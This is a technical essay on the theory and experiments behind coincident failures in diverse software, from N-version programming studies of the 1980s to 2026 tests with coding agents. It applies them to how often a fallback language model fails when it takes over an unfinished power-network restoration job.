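Varying difficulty also weakens voting. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, where no input has a difficulty above 0.1. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With varying difficulty, the same reliability takes 17 programs. On inputs with a difficulty above 0.5, adding voters makes failure more likely, since the majority is usually wrong.

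### A fallback that finds different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams work in the same way, so a single difficulty function describes them both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ. A manager might make two teams use different programming languages or tests. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a fallback from another company, trained on different data. If methods A and B have difficulty functions tA and tB, then

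P(both fail) = E[tA × tB] = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B too. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, and the probability that both fail is then lower than the product of their separate failure probabilities. If at least one of the two methods is certain to succeed on each input, the systems never fail together, although each may fail often.

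Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that 1% of inputs are hard for A and another 1% are hard for B, with no overlap. They fail together on 7 inputs in a million, less than half the 16 predicted by multiplying their failure rates. But if half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on about 450 in a million. The covariance in this example is negative only if fewer than 1% of A's hard inputs are hard for B, because 1% of all inputs are hard for B. The primary's hard inputs are unlikely to be easier than the rest for a weaker model, so an operator shouldn't assume a negative covariance without measuring it. Littlewood and Miller calculated one positive and one negative correlation from experiments, and Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived.

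A positive covariance doesn't make diversity useless. Because (tA − tB)² can't be negative, E[tA × tB] is never greater than the average of E[tA²] and E[tB²]. If two A systems and two B systems would make equally good pairs, a mixed pair is therefore at least as good as either. (This holds for pairs. With majority voting among three systems, mixing methods can do harm.)

A fallback model is usually weaker, however, and diversity may not make up for that. If B fails on half of the hard inputs and 0.5% of the easy ones, A and B fail together on 0.15% of inputs, while two A systems would fail together on 0.09%. But the operator may not have a second A, since an order or outage that removes one copy of a model generally removes them all.

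### From pairs to a standby

These formulas apply when two systems work on the same input and one correct response is enough, as when either of two circuits can shut down a reactor. After a cut-off, only the fallback is working, so the operator needs to know how likely it is to fail on the input it takes over. Neither Eckhardt and Lee nor Littlewood and Miller derived this probability, but deriving it from the difficulty function takes only one more step.

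Let t(x) be the fallback's difficulty function and c(x) the probability that input x causes a cut-off. In an outage unrelated to the agent's work, c is the same for every input. The fallback then takes over on an ordinary input and fails with its average probability, E[t], which is 0.4% in the example.

If the input does affect the cut-off, some inputs are more common at a cut-off than in normal operation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent was working on input x is proportional to the frequency of x multiplied by c(x). Averaging the fallback's difficulty with these weights gives

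P(fallback fails, given a cut-off) = E[c × t] / E[c]

Suppose a safety filter blocks 0.1% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones:

E[c] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299

E[c × t] = 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00060

When the fallback takes over, it fails with a probability of about 0.20, some 50 times its average. The model is unchanged, but two thirds of its takeovers now come from the hard 1% of inputs.

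The formula also equals E[t] + Cov(c, t) / E[c], so the danger depends on whether the filter tends to block tasks that are hard for the fallback. If the filter mostly stops harmless routine work, the covariance is negative and the fallback does better than its average. This may describe some of the switches caused by Anthropic's July classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The covariance is more likely to be positive for a filter that reacts to traces of an intruder in a power network's logs.

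A harness may also switch models because the primary's answer failed a check. If the check catches every error, c(x) is the primary's difficulty function. If the fallback has the same difficulty function, the formula gives the 23% calculated earlier for a second system when the first has just failed.

A single failure rate for all failovers hides how often the fallback fails after the filter triggers. Suppose outages also cut off the primary on 0.3% of inputs, regardless of difficulty, and so cause about half of all failovers. The fallback fails on 0.4% of the inputs it takes over after an outage and 20% of those it takes over after the filter triggers, but the combined rate is about 10%. An operator should record the cause of each failover with its result, and test the fallback on inputs that have actually triggered the filter.

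The fallback for the agent restoring power has to complete twenty more steps. If the steps after the first are ordinary and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error is 7.7% after an outage and 26% after a block by the filter.

### Inherited errors and the loss of both models

So far the fallback has been available and has started from correct work. Dropping these two assumptions adds two terms. Let L be the probability that the fallback is unavailable too, I the probability that the unfinished work contains an error that the fallback does not correct, and R the probability that the fallback makes an error of its own. If I and R apply to cases in which nothing else has yet gone wrong, then

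P(failure after a cut-off) = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − I) × (1 − R)

The difficulty function also helps to estimate I. A primary that fails on 0.4% of inputs has a 7.7% chance of making at least one error in the first twenty steps. A fallback that accepts the earlier work inherits any such errors. If the fallback has the same difficulty function but redoes every earlier step without seeing the primary's answer and corrects the errors it finds, only errors that both models make survive. The chance of at least one then falls to 1.8%. If the two models failed independently, it would be about 0.03%. Coincident failure therefore affects a fallback largely through the errors it inherits.

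The next table uses the 1.8% and assumes, purely for illustration, a 5% chance of losing both models.

| Cause of the cut-off | Both models lost | Inherited error | Fallback's own error | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage unrelated to the input | 5% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Filter that blocks mostly hard inputs | 5% | 1.8% | 26% | 31% |

In practice L also depends on the cause, since some outages and some blocked texts stop both models. The operator should keep the terms separate when deciding whether to stop or continue, because losing both models leaves the network half restored, whereas a wrong command could energise a line that a crew is repairing.

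Some evidence suggests that an agent's earlier errors affect whether it succeeds. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) counted malformed tool calls, exceptions and rejected actions in agents' runs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 40.2% of the runs that contained such an error and 62.5% of those that didn't. But difficult tasks cause both errors and failures, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm the errors themselves did. Also, no second model took over in these runs.

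### A backup simple enough to be perfect

For two complex systems, the covariance is hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid it when one system is very simple. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, and engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

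Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex system A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and pB the probability that the simple system B is not perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

A perfect B never fails, so both systems can fail only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a flaw does not depend on any particular input, so it gives no information about whether A fails on that input. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

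A misunderstood requirement could still make both systems fail. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C of a common cause, which changes the bound to C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. They consider 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB plausible for a well-made system. These values give a bound of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from the common cause.

In the power network, B could be a stop routine, a short piece of ordinary code that blocks all further commands if, for example, the load on a transformer passes a limit. The agent should also stop then, so a dangerous operation continues only if both fail. Engineers can state exactly what the routine must do and prove that the code does it. If the agent misses 0.4% of the necessary stops and there is a 1% chance that the routine is flawed, both fail in at most 4 in 100,000 cases, plus the allowance for common causes.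 Two language models with the difficulty function used earlier would both miss 90 in 100,000.

The bound doesn't help when the second system is another language model. A single observed failure disproves perfection, and nobody can expect a general-purpose model to get through realistic tests without one. pB is therefore 1, and the bound becomes pA, as though there were no second model. The second model may still be useful, but the operator has to measure the covariance to find out.

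A stop routine can't complete the remaining steps, and it suits only operations that can stop in a safe state. A half-restored network may not be safe. The routine can also stop the work needlessly, a risk that Littlewood and Rushby calculate separately. Even a routine that works exactly as designed can do harm if its rule is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby cite American Airlines Flight 903, which stalled in 1997. Its monitoring equipment was built to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The equipment triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

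### How far the assumptions hold for language models

The first assumption is that the systems are chosen at random. But an operator has two particular models, which may be better or worse together than the average pair. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance formula also works for a known pair if the difficulty function is replaced by each system's own probability of failing on each input. For an ordinary program, this probability is 0 if it succeeds on the input and 1 if it fails. A language model can answer the same input correctly once and wrongly the next time, so its probability lies in between. Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that the theory allows for such intermediate values.

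Operators of language models can estimate the difficulty of an input by running the fallback on it a hundred times, whereas researchers studying conventional programs would need many separately written ones. Repeated runs also help to test whether software that predicts agents' failures can distinguish a good run from a bad one on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes how such software can score well on a benchmark merely by recognising hard tasks. Software that does only this could help an operator decide which jobs to give the fallback, but not when to interrupt a run that is going wrong.

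Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the two draws are independent. Salako and Strigini drop this assumption. An uncertain influence that affects both systems adds a covariance on each individual input, on top of the effect of varying difficulty. Suppose a clause in the switching procedure is equally likely to be clear or ambiguous, and each model misreads it 10% of the time if it is clear and 50% if it is ambiguous. Each model then misreads it 30% of the time overall, and both do so 13% of the time, instead of the 9% that independence would give.

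In a handoff, the primary's transcript is a shared influence, because the fallback reads it. Hiding it would keep the models more independent, but may make the pair less reliable. Salako and Strigini point out that communication between teams can improve both systems enough to make the pair more reliable, even though their remaining failures coincide more often. A note in the transcript that steps 27 and 31 must be swapped could have the same effect. Reading it exposes the fallback to the primary's mistakes, but without it the fallback would probably overload the transformer.

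Testing can also make two systems more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the basic probability models describe programs at a single point in time, whereas debugging can make each program more reliable and the pair less diverse. Engineers who adjust both AI models' prompts to fix the same failed cases may cause the same trade-off.

The next assumption is that the mix of inputs stays fixed. If hard inputs rise from 1% to 10% during a crisis, the average probability of failure in the example rises from 0.4% to 3.1%, and joint failures become ten times as common, even though neither system has changed. Failure rates measured on logs from ordinary days are therefore a poor estimate of the rates during a blackout. An operator can partly correct for this by measuring failures separately for each class of input and weighting them by the mix expected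 in an emergency. However, difficulty also varies within a class. If half of the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0 and half 0.6, their average would still be 0.3, but two systems would fail together on 18% of them instead of 9%.

The assumption that fits agents worst is that each input is independent of those before it. In an agent's run, one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, scores each run with several checks. For 12 of 15 models, failed checks clustered, so runs tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four. For the best models, the clustering remained on easy and medium tasks even after adjustment for differences in difficulty.

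Clustering changes the chance of at least one error in the remaining twenty steps. Suppose that every input in a job is as easy or hard as the first. After an outage, that chance falls from 7.7% to 3%, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. After a block by the filter, it rises from 26% to 67%, because most of those runs begin with a hard input and stay hard.

Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long stretch of work, such as an entire flight, as a single input. For the power network, x would then be the complete situation at the cut-off, including the history, and t(x) the probability that the fallback gets the rest of the job wrong. The formula for input-triggered cut-offs still holds, and nobody has to model how one step affects the next. However, each test is then a whole simulated handoff. They calculate that 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in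 1,000 inputs takes about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure. Even a limit of one failure in 100 would take about 460.

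## Experiments with independently written programs, and the dispute over them

Probability theory explains why separately built systems fail on the same inputs, but not how often real ones do. The best-known measurements date from the 1980s, when researchers had many people independently write the same program and counted the inputs on which more than one version failed. The results started an angry dispute about whether more careful development would have prevented these shared failures.

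### N-version programming

In 1977 and 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed that several teams each write a program from the same specification, without contact with each other. All the versions would run on every input, and a voter would output the answer that most of them gave. Avizienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), presented this as the software counterpart of hardware with several redundant channels. Identical hardware channels are useful because their parts wear out at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so the versions have to be different programs.

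The method became known as N-version programming, N being the number of versions. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Avizienis suggested that voting might make up for leaving out much of the usual testing, and someone else proposed buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Avizienis acknowledged that the method depended on separate work making similar errors unlikely, which he called a conjecture. Nobody had tested it properly. In two earlier experiments, researchers had treated agreement between two programs as proof that both were right, so they missed any errors the programs shared, which are the kind that defeat a vote.

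### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson published the first rigorous test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, who wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether the points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, and Knight and Leveson had already corrected the ambiguities it exposed.

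Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same mistake from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events would occur in about twenty years of real use.

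Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many inputs should defeat two or more programs. If p1, p2 and so on are the programs' observed failure rates, then under independence

P(no program fails) = P0 = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p27)

P(exactly one fails) = P1 = P0 × [p1 / (1 − p1) + … + p27 / (1 − p27)]

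P(two or more fail) = Pm = 1 − P0 − P1

For n inputs, of which K defeat two or more programs, the test statistic is

z = (K − n × Pm) / √(n × Pm × (1 − Pm))

If the programs failed independently, their failure rates would produce about 126 coincident failures in the million inputs. There were 1,255, which gives a z of 100.51. With independent failures, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time.

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
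|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which three or more failed would have been less than one, but there were 704.

By these counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random from the remaining 26 failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% over all inputs. The other program was therefore 26 times as likely to fail when the first had failed, but it was still right in 98% of those cases.

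A shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain the coincidences, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### Different mistakes, the same failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Some of the students who wrote them had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

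Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with the computer's limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but only eight inputs made more than one of the four fail.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and found that apparently unrelated errors also produced correlated failures. They concluded that some special inputs cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once, so programmers can go wrong on the same input in different ways. They thought small changes in how the programmers worked would not have helped much.

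While investigating programs for a nuclear reactor, the software safety researcher Peter Bishop identified another mechanism that can make failures coincide. According to his *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), internal errors often don't affect a program's output. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of several conditions is true. An error in one condition then matters only when all the others are false. If that is so on 5% of inputs, and two programs each get a different condition wrong 1% of the time, each program visibly fails on 0.05% of inputs. Although the errors are independent, the visible failures coincide 20 times as often as independence predicts, because the same inputs expose both errors.

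The missile specification is full of such either-or logic. Bishop estimated that hiding errors in this way could make coincident failures roughly ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and called the problem something of a worst case. The average pair of programs in the experiment failed together about 36 times as often as independent failures would coincide, which is within that range. Much of the excess may therefore come from this particular problem rather than from the habits of programmers.

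### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment in papers and talks. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They chose which of their critics' passages to quote, but they quote at length and answer each one.

Avizienis complained that the results measured only "classroom programmers". The reply points out that UCLA's programmers were students too, although they worked in pairs, for pay and during the summer. It adds that one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience still had failures that coincided with those of a Virginia student with none. The first point answers the comparison with UCLA, but one experienced programmer is little evidence about professionals in general. Bishop describes a better test,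 in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. All the faults left in the final programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, and two of them appeared in two programs each. Experience seems to remove many of the mistakes that students make, but not those caused by flaws in the specification.

The critics also argued that N-version programming is a strict development process, which Knight and Leveson had not followed. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the definitions Avizienis had published by then, and that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one UCLA experiment. They conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been harder. They were right that the critics had no data showing that a stricter process would make failures independent. But later results gave the critics some support. According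 to Bishop, 11 of 12 programs in a flight-control experiment that used the stricter process had no known faults after the second acceptance test. This made it unlikely that two programs would fail together, but it doesn't show that any remaining faults would have caused independent failures.

Avizienis and Lyu objected that the six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. UCLA's latest specification had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it stated only what the program should do, while UCLA's also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. They quoted the UCLA team's admission that one part was "overspecified". Their answer is convincing, because prescribing algorithms and intermediate results makes programs more alike. A stronger objection would have been Bishop's point that the either-or logic of this problem exposes unrelated errors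 on the same inputs.

Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 inputs completely unacceptable for life-critical systems. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of that standard, but said that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 inputs served only to screen them for the experiment. The criticism had some merit, because a program as bad as the worst of the 27 has a 14% chance of passing 200 random inputs and almost no chance of passing 2,000. A longer test would have removed or improved the worst programs, but a later analysis of the same data shows that it would not necessarily have made the others fail independently.

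They also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if most versions make similar errors, since the voter can detect other disagreements. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which definition fits depends on whether the system can stop safely. On a railway, the signals can turn red when two programs disagree. A missile defence system that produces no answer has failed, and so has an agent that stops with half the district without power, if the network can't safely stay in that state.

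The critics' weakest claim was that they had obtained different results. Before acceptance, UCLA's six programs had contained only one identical pair among 82 faults, but this did not show that the programs failed independently. Brilliant and colleagues showed that different faults can make programs fail together, and the UCLA team had not published failure rates. Knight and Leveson could also cite a NASA experiment, in which Kelly himself took part, that again found that failures were not independent.

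Knight and Leveson insisted that their only conclusion was that independence did not hold for this problem, but they had also advised postponing the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence was available. That was a reasonable warning about reliability figures based on independence, but their data could not show whether the method was better or worse than spending the same money on testing. A larger experiment could not easily settle the matter for the most critical systems either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption where the permitted failure rates are extremely low.

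### The NASA experiment and a repeat in Hong Kong

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) used 20 versions of an aerospace program that calculates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors and has to recognise and ignore any that fail. Sixty programmers from four US universities developed and certified the versions, with a team of two writing each one. NASA's report on the development stage, *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, reproduces more than 200 of the programmers' questions about the specification.

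Voting helped much less than its supporters had hoped. Bishop reports that the average trio of programs failed a quarter as often as a single program, but results varied widely. Between 60% and 80% of trios, depending on the operating mode, corrected every failure. Among trios with more than one faulty program, about a tenth improved reliability by 20% or less.

Most of the programmers' mistakes were not shared. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing revealed 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to find with ordinary testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Bishop describes a case in which two different faults caused bursts of coincident failures. Both were in the part of the program that decides which sensors are broken, so both tended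 to take effect just when a sensor failed.

In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same program again, from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the programs first had to pass about 1,200 test cases. Only four of the 34 failed on any of a further 100,000 random inputs. Those four produced 57 coincident failures, compared with about 63 expected if the programs failed independently.

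This is the best evidence for the critics, one of whom, Lyu, helped to run the study. It is weak evidence for independence, because the total hides departures from independence in both directions. One pair of programs failed together 25 times, compared with eight expected if failures were independent, and another pair never did, compared with 17 expected. Cai and colleagues also overstate the benefit of voting among three programs, which they put at 900 to 20,000 times. Part of their calculation counts each coincident failure in only one trio, although every pair of programs belongs to 32 trios. Counting all 32 gives an improvement of about 460 times, still far more than in the NASA experiment. The corrected specification and the longer acceptance test probably both contributed to the larger improvement, but the study can't separate their effects from those of 17 years of changes in how universities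 teach programming.

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

In 1997, the software researcher Les Hatton argued that the dispute over independence had obscured the practical choice of whether to spend a given budget on three ordinary programs or one very good one. He concluded that the three would usually be the better choice, even though their failures are dependent, and that their advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

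In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked this against the data from both American experiments. They simulated a better development process by removing the worst of the 27 missile programs one at a time. For the NASA programs, they compared situations in which the program was more reliable with situations in which it was less reliable. The table shows some of their results, in failures per million inputs.

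| Programs | One program | Vote among three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 missile programs | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Without the four worst | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Without the ten worst | 58 | 1 | 59 times |
| NASA: one sensor already broken, no new failure | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA: one sensor already broken, another fails | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| NASA: two sensors already broken, a third fails | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

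Voting among three of the missile programs cut failures by a factor of 19 on average compared with a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640. Removing the four worst programs, the ones a longer acceptance test would have been most likely to catch, lowered the factor to 7. With independent failures, removing them would have raised it to more than 1,700. Better testing would therefore have improved the programs but left their failures strongly dependent.

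Only some of these data support Hatton's expectation that the advantage of voting grows with reliability. The advantage grew, though unevenly, as more of the worst missile programs were removed, and the later figures rest on a handful of coincident failures. The NASA programs gained least from voting where they were already most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a new set of programs will follow.

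Hatton's argument depends on cost, which has changed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

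### Thousands of contest programs

With 27 programs, researchers can measure the difficulty of an input only roughly. If eight fail on an input, its estimated difficulty is 30%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 50%. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) uses 36,123 programs written to one specification, and with that many the same estimate would be accurate to about half a percentage point. The paper studies the faults people make and applies the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller to the programs.

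The programs came from an online contest site that automatically checks each submission and tells the programmer whether it is correct. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) describes the whole collection, which contains more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. Its size addresses the limitation Knight and Leveson had stressed most, which was that their result might apply only to their own problem. However, contest programs are small, and programmers can submit a guess and wait for the verdict, which would be unsafe with a reactor or a power network. The collection is therefore better suited to testing the theory of coincident failure than to estimating how often professionally built systems fail together.

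### From parallel programs to a fallback model

All these programs ran from beginning to end on the same inputs, most were of similar quality, and a voter could compare their answers. A fallback model is usually weaker than the primary, works alone and takes over an unfinished job. The 19-fold improvement therefore doesn't apply to a fallback model, because once the primary is cut off there are no other answers to outvote the fallback's.

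The chance that a second program fails where the first has failed is more relevant, at least when the harness switches because the primary got something wrong. The average of 1.8% is a poor guide to any particular pair. Knight and Leveson's program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs. Program 20, written in California, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. As a backup for program 8, it would have been right on 99.9% of all inputs but on none of those where program 8 was wrong. But eight of the 18 Californian programs never failed on the same input as program 8. Neither separate failure rates nor different origins show whether a primary and its fallback fail on the same inputs, so an operator has to test the actual pair together.

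An operator can start by comparing the two models' answers, which takes little effort. Bishop reports that running programs side by side and investigating every disagreement found 31 of 33 distinct faults in the reactor programs. In the replay test suggested earlier, the fallback proposes the next step from an old record. The operator could also run the primary on that record and give engineers only the disagreements to examine. This method misses cases where both models make the same mistake.

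Shared mistakes are especially likely to come from the written procedure. In a German experiment with reactor software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own errors but few of those that came from the specification. If the switching procedure omits a hazard, a better fallback model may follow the faulty procedure more exactly. Bishop suggests diversity at a higher level in such cases, with a safeguard that works differently and doesn't depend on the same requirements.

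These experiments barely address unfinished work, though UCLA's six-language experiment came close. When a version failed, the system could restart it with values taken from the other versions, but only values listed in the specification. According to the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, some programmers had added variables that weren't listed, which the system neither checked nor corrected, and the versions then disagreed. The UCLA team called these "underground variables" and made a rule against them. The primary's unrecorded decision to swap steps 27 and 31 is a variable of this kind. Programmers can follow the UCLA rule by not adding such variables, but a model restoring a power network has to make such decisions as it goes.

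## Experiments on shared errors among AI models

Now that AI agents can write programs cheaply, researchers have repeated the 1986 missile experiment with models in place of students. Others have compared hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. In both kinds of study, models fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, even when they are from rival companies.

### The missile program, written by coding agents

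Ron and colleagues gave the original specification and its 15 worked examples to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models in total, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, making 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass tests on 200 random inputs, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer.

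The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven of them never failed, including all the Codex programs that passed the acceptance test. By comparison, six of the 27 student programs never failed.

The other 21 programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, whereas independence predicts 115. The ratio is 3.7, compared with ten in 1986, but this comparison understates the correlation among the agents' programs. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about three quarters of the 115. Without that program, independence would predict about 30 coincident failures, and the observed number would hardly change.

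Nearly all of these coincident failures have the same cause. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. A program with this bug would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 3.

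Ron and colleagues don't break the 429 inputs down by cause, but their other figures show that the circle bug accounts for 419 of them. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions. At least two of them failed together on exactly 419 inputs, and the count is the same for the Python programs and for the Pascal programs. These counts, the overlaps between pairs of programs and the voting results together imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The other ten inputs caused one pair of programs to fail, probably two written by Gemini that had interpreted an ambiguous rule about angles in the same way.

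The paper attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for the angle rule, but the circle conditions are clear, and the agents used the wrong geometry. A better-written switching procedure would not prevent that kind of mistake.

The agents' programs were individually better than the students' but shared their errors more widely. In 1986, no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. In the agents' experiment, 419 inputs each caused 18 of the 48 programs to fail, across all three languages. By these counts, when one of the agents' programs failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% in 1986. Leaving out the worst of the agents' programs raises their figure to about 30%.

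Voting still reduced failures: on average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed. Almost all the failures under voting came from the 31% of trios in which at least two programs share the circle bug, because the faulty programs form the majority.

A standby works alone, so it gets none of this benefit. If an outage removed the primary, a standby chosen at random from these programs would fail at its usual rate, on average 387 inputs in a million. If the harness switched because it had detected an error in the primary's output, the standby would repeat the failure about 15% of the time.

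The experiment has two weaknesses. The 1986 study is famous, so the models may have seen its specification in training. Each model also wrote only one program per language, so the experiment doesn't show how much a second attempt by the same model would differ.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and prompt, producing about 200,000 programs in total. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. Two thirds of these tests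 were edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

If two programs fail F1 and F2 of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F1 × F2 / T. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair by how many standard deviations the observed number lay above the expected number. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected number is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they score 3 if they fail the same three tests. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The paper concludes that failures coincide more under difficult conditions. If so, a fallback that takes over at an unusual moment would be more likely to share the failures of the model it replaces. But the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which may explain some or all of the difference.

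Mixing models reduced the correlation, but not by much. On ordinary tests, the correlation score was 0.36 lower on average for two programs by different models than for two by the same model. Using different prompts lowered it by only 0.03. The table shows how this affected the benefit of a majority vote among three programs, measured as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have brought.

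| What varied | All three the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Voting raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. No combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Most of the models were small or already old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would perform.

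Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same flaw. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of its layout. Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse in the students' programs, where different mistakes led to failures on the same inputs. If a primary and a fallback model fail on different test cases, an operator therefore can't conclude that their failures have different causes.

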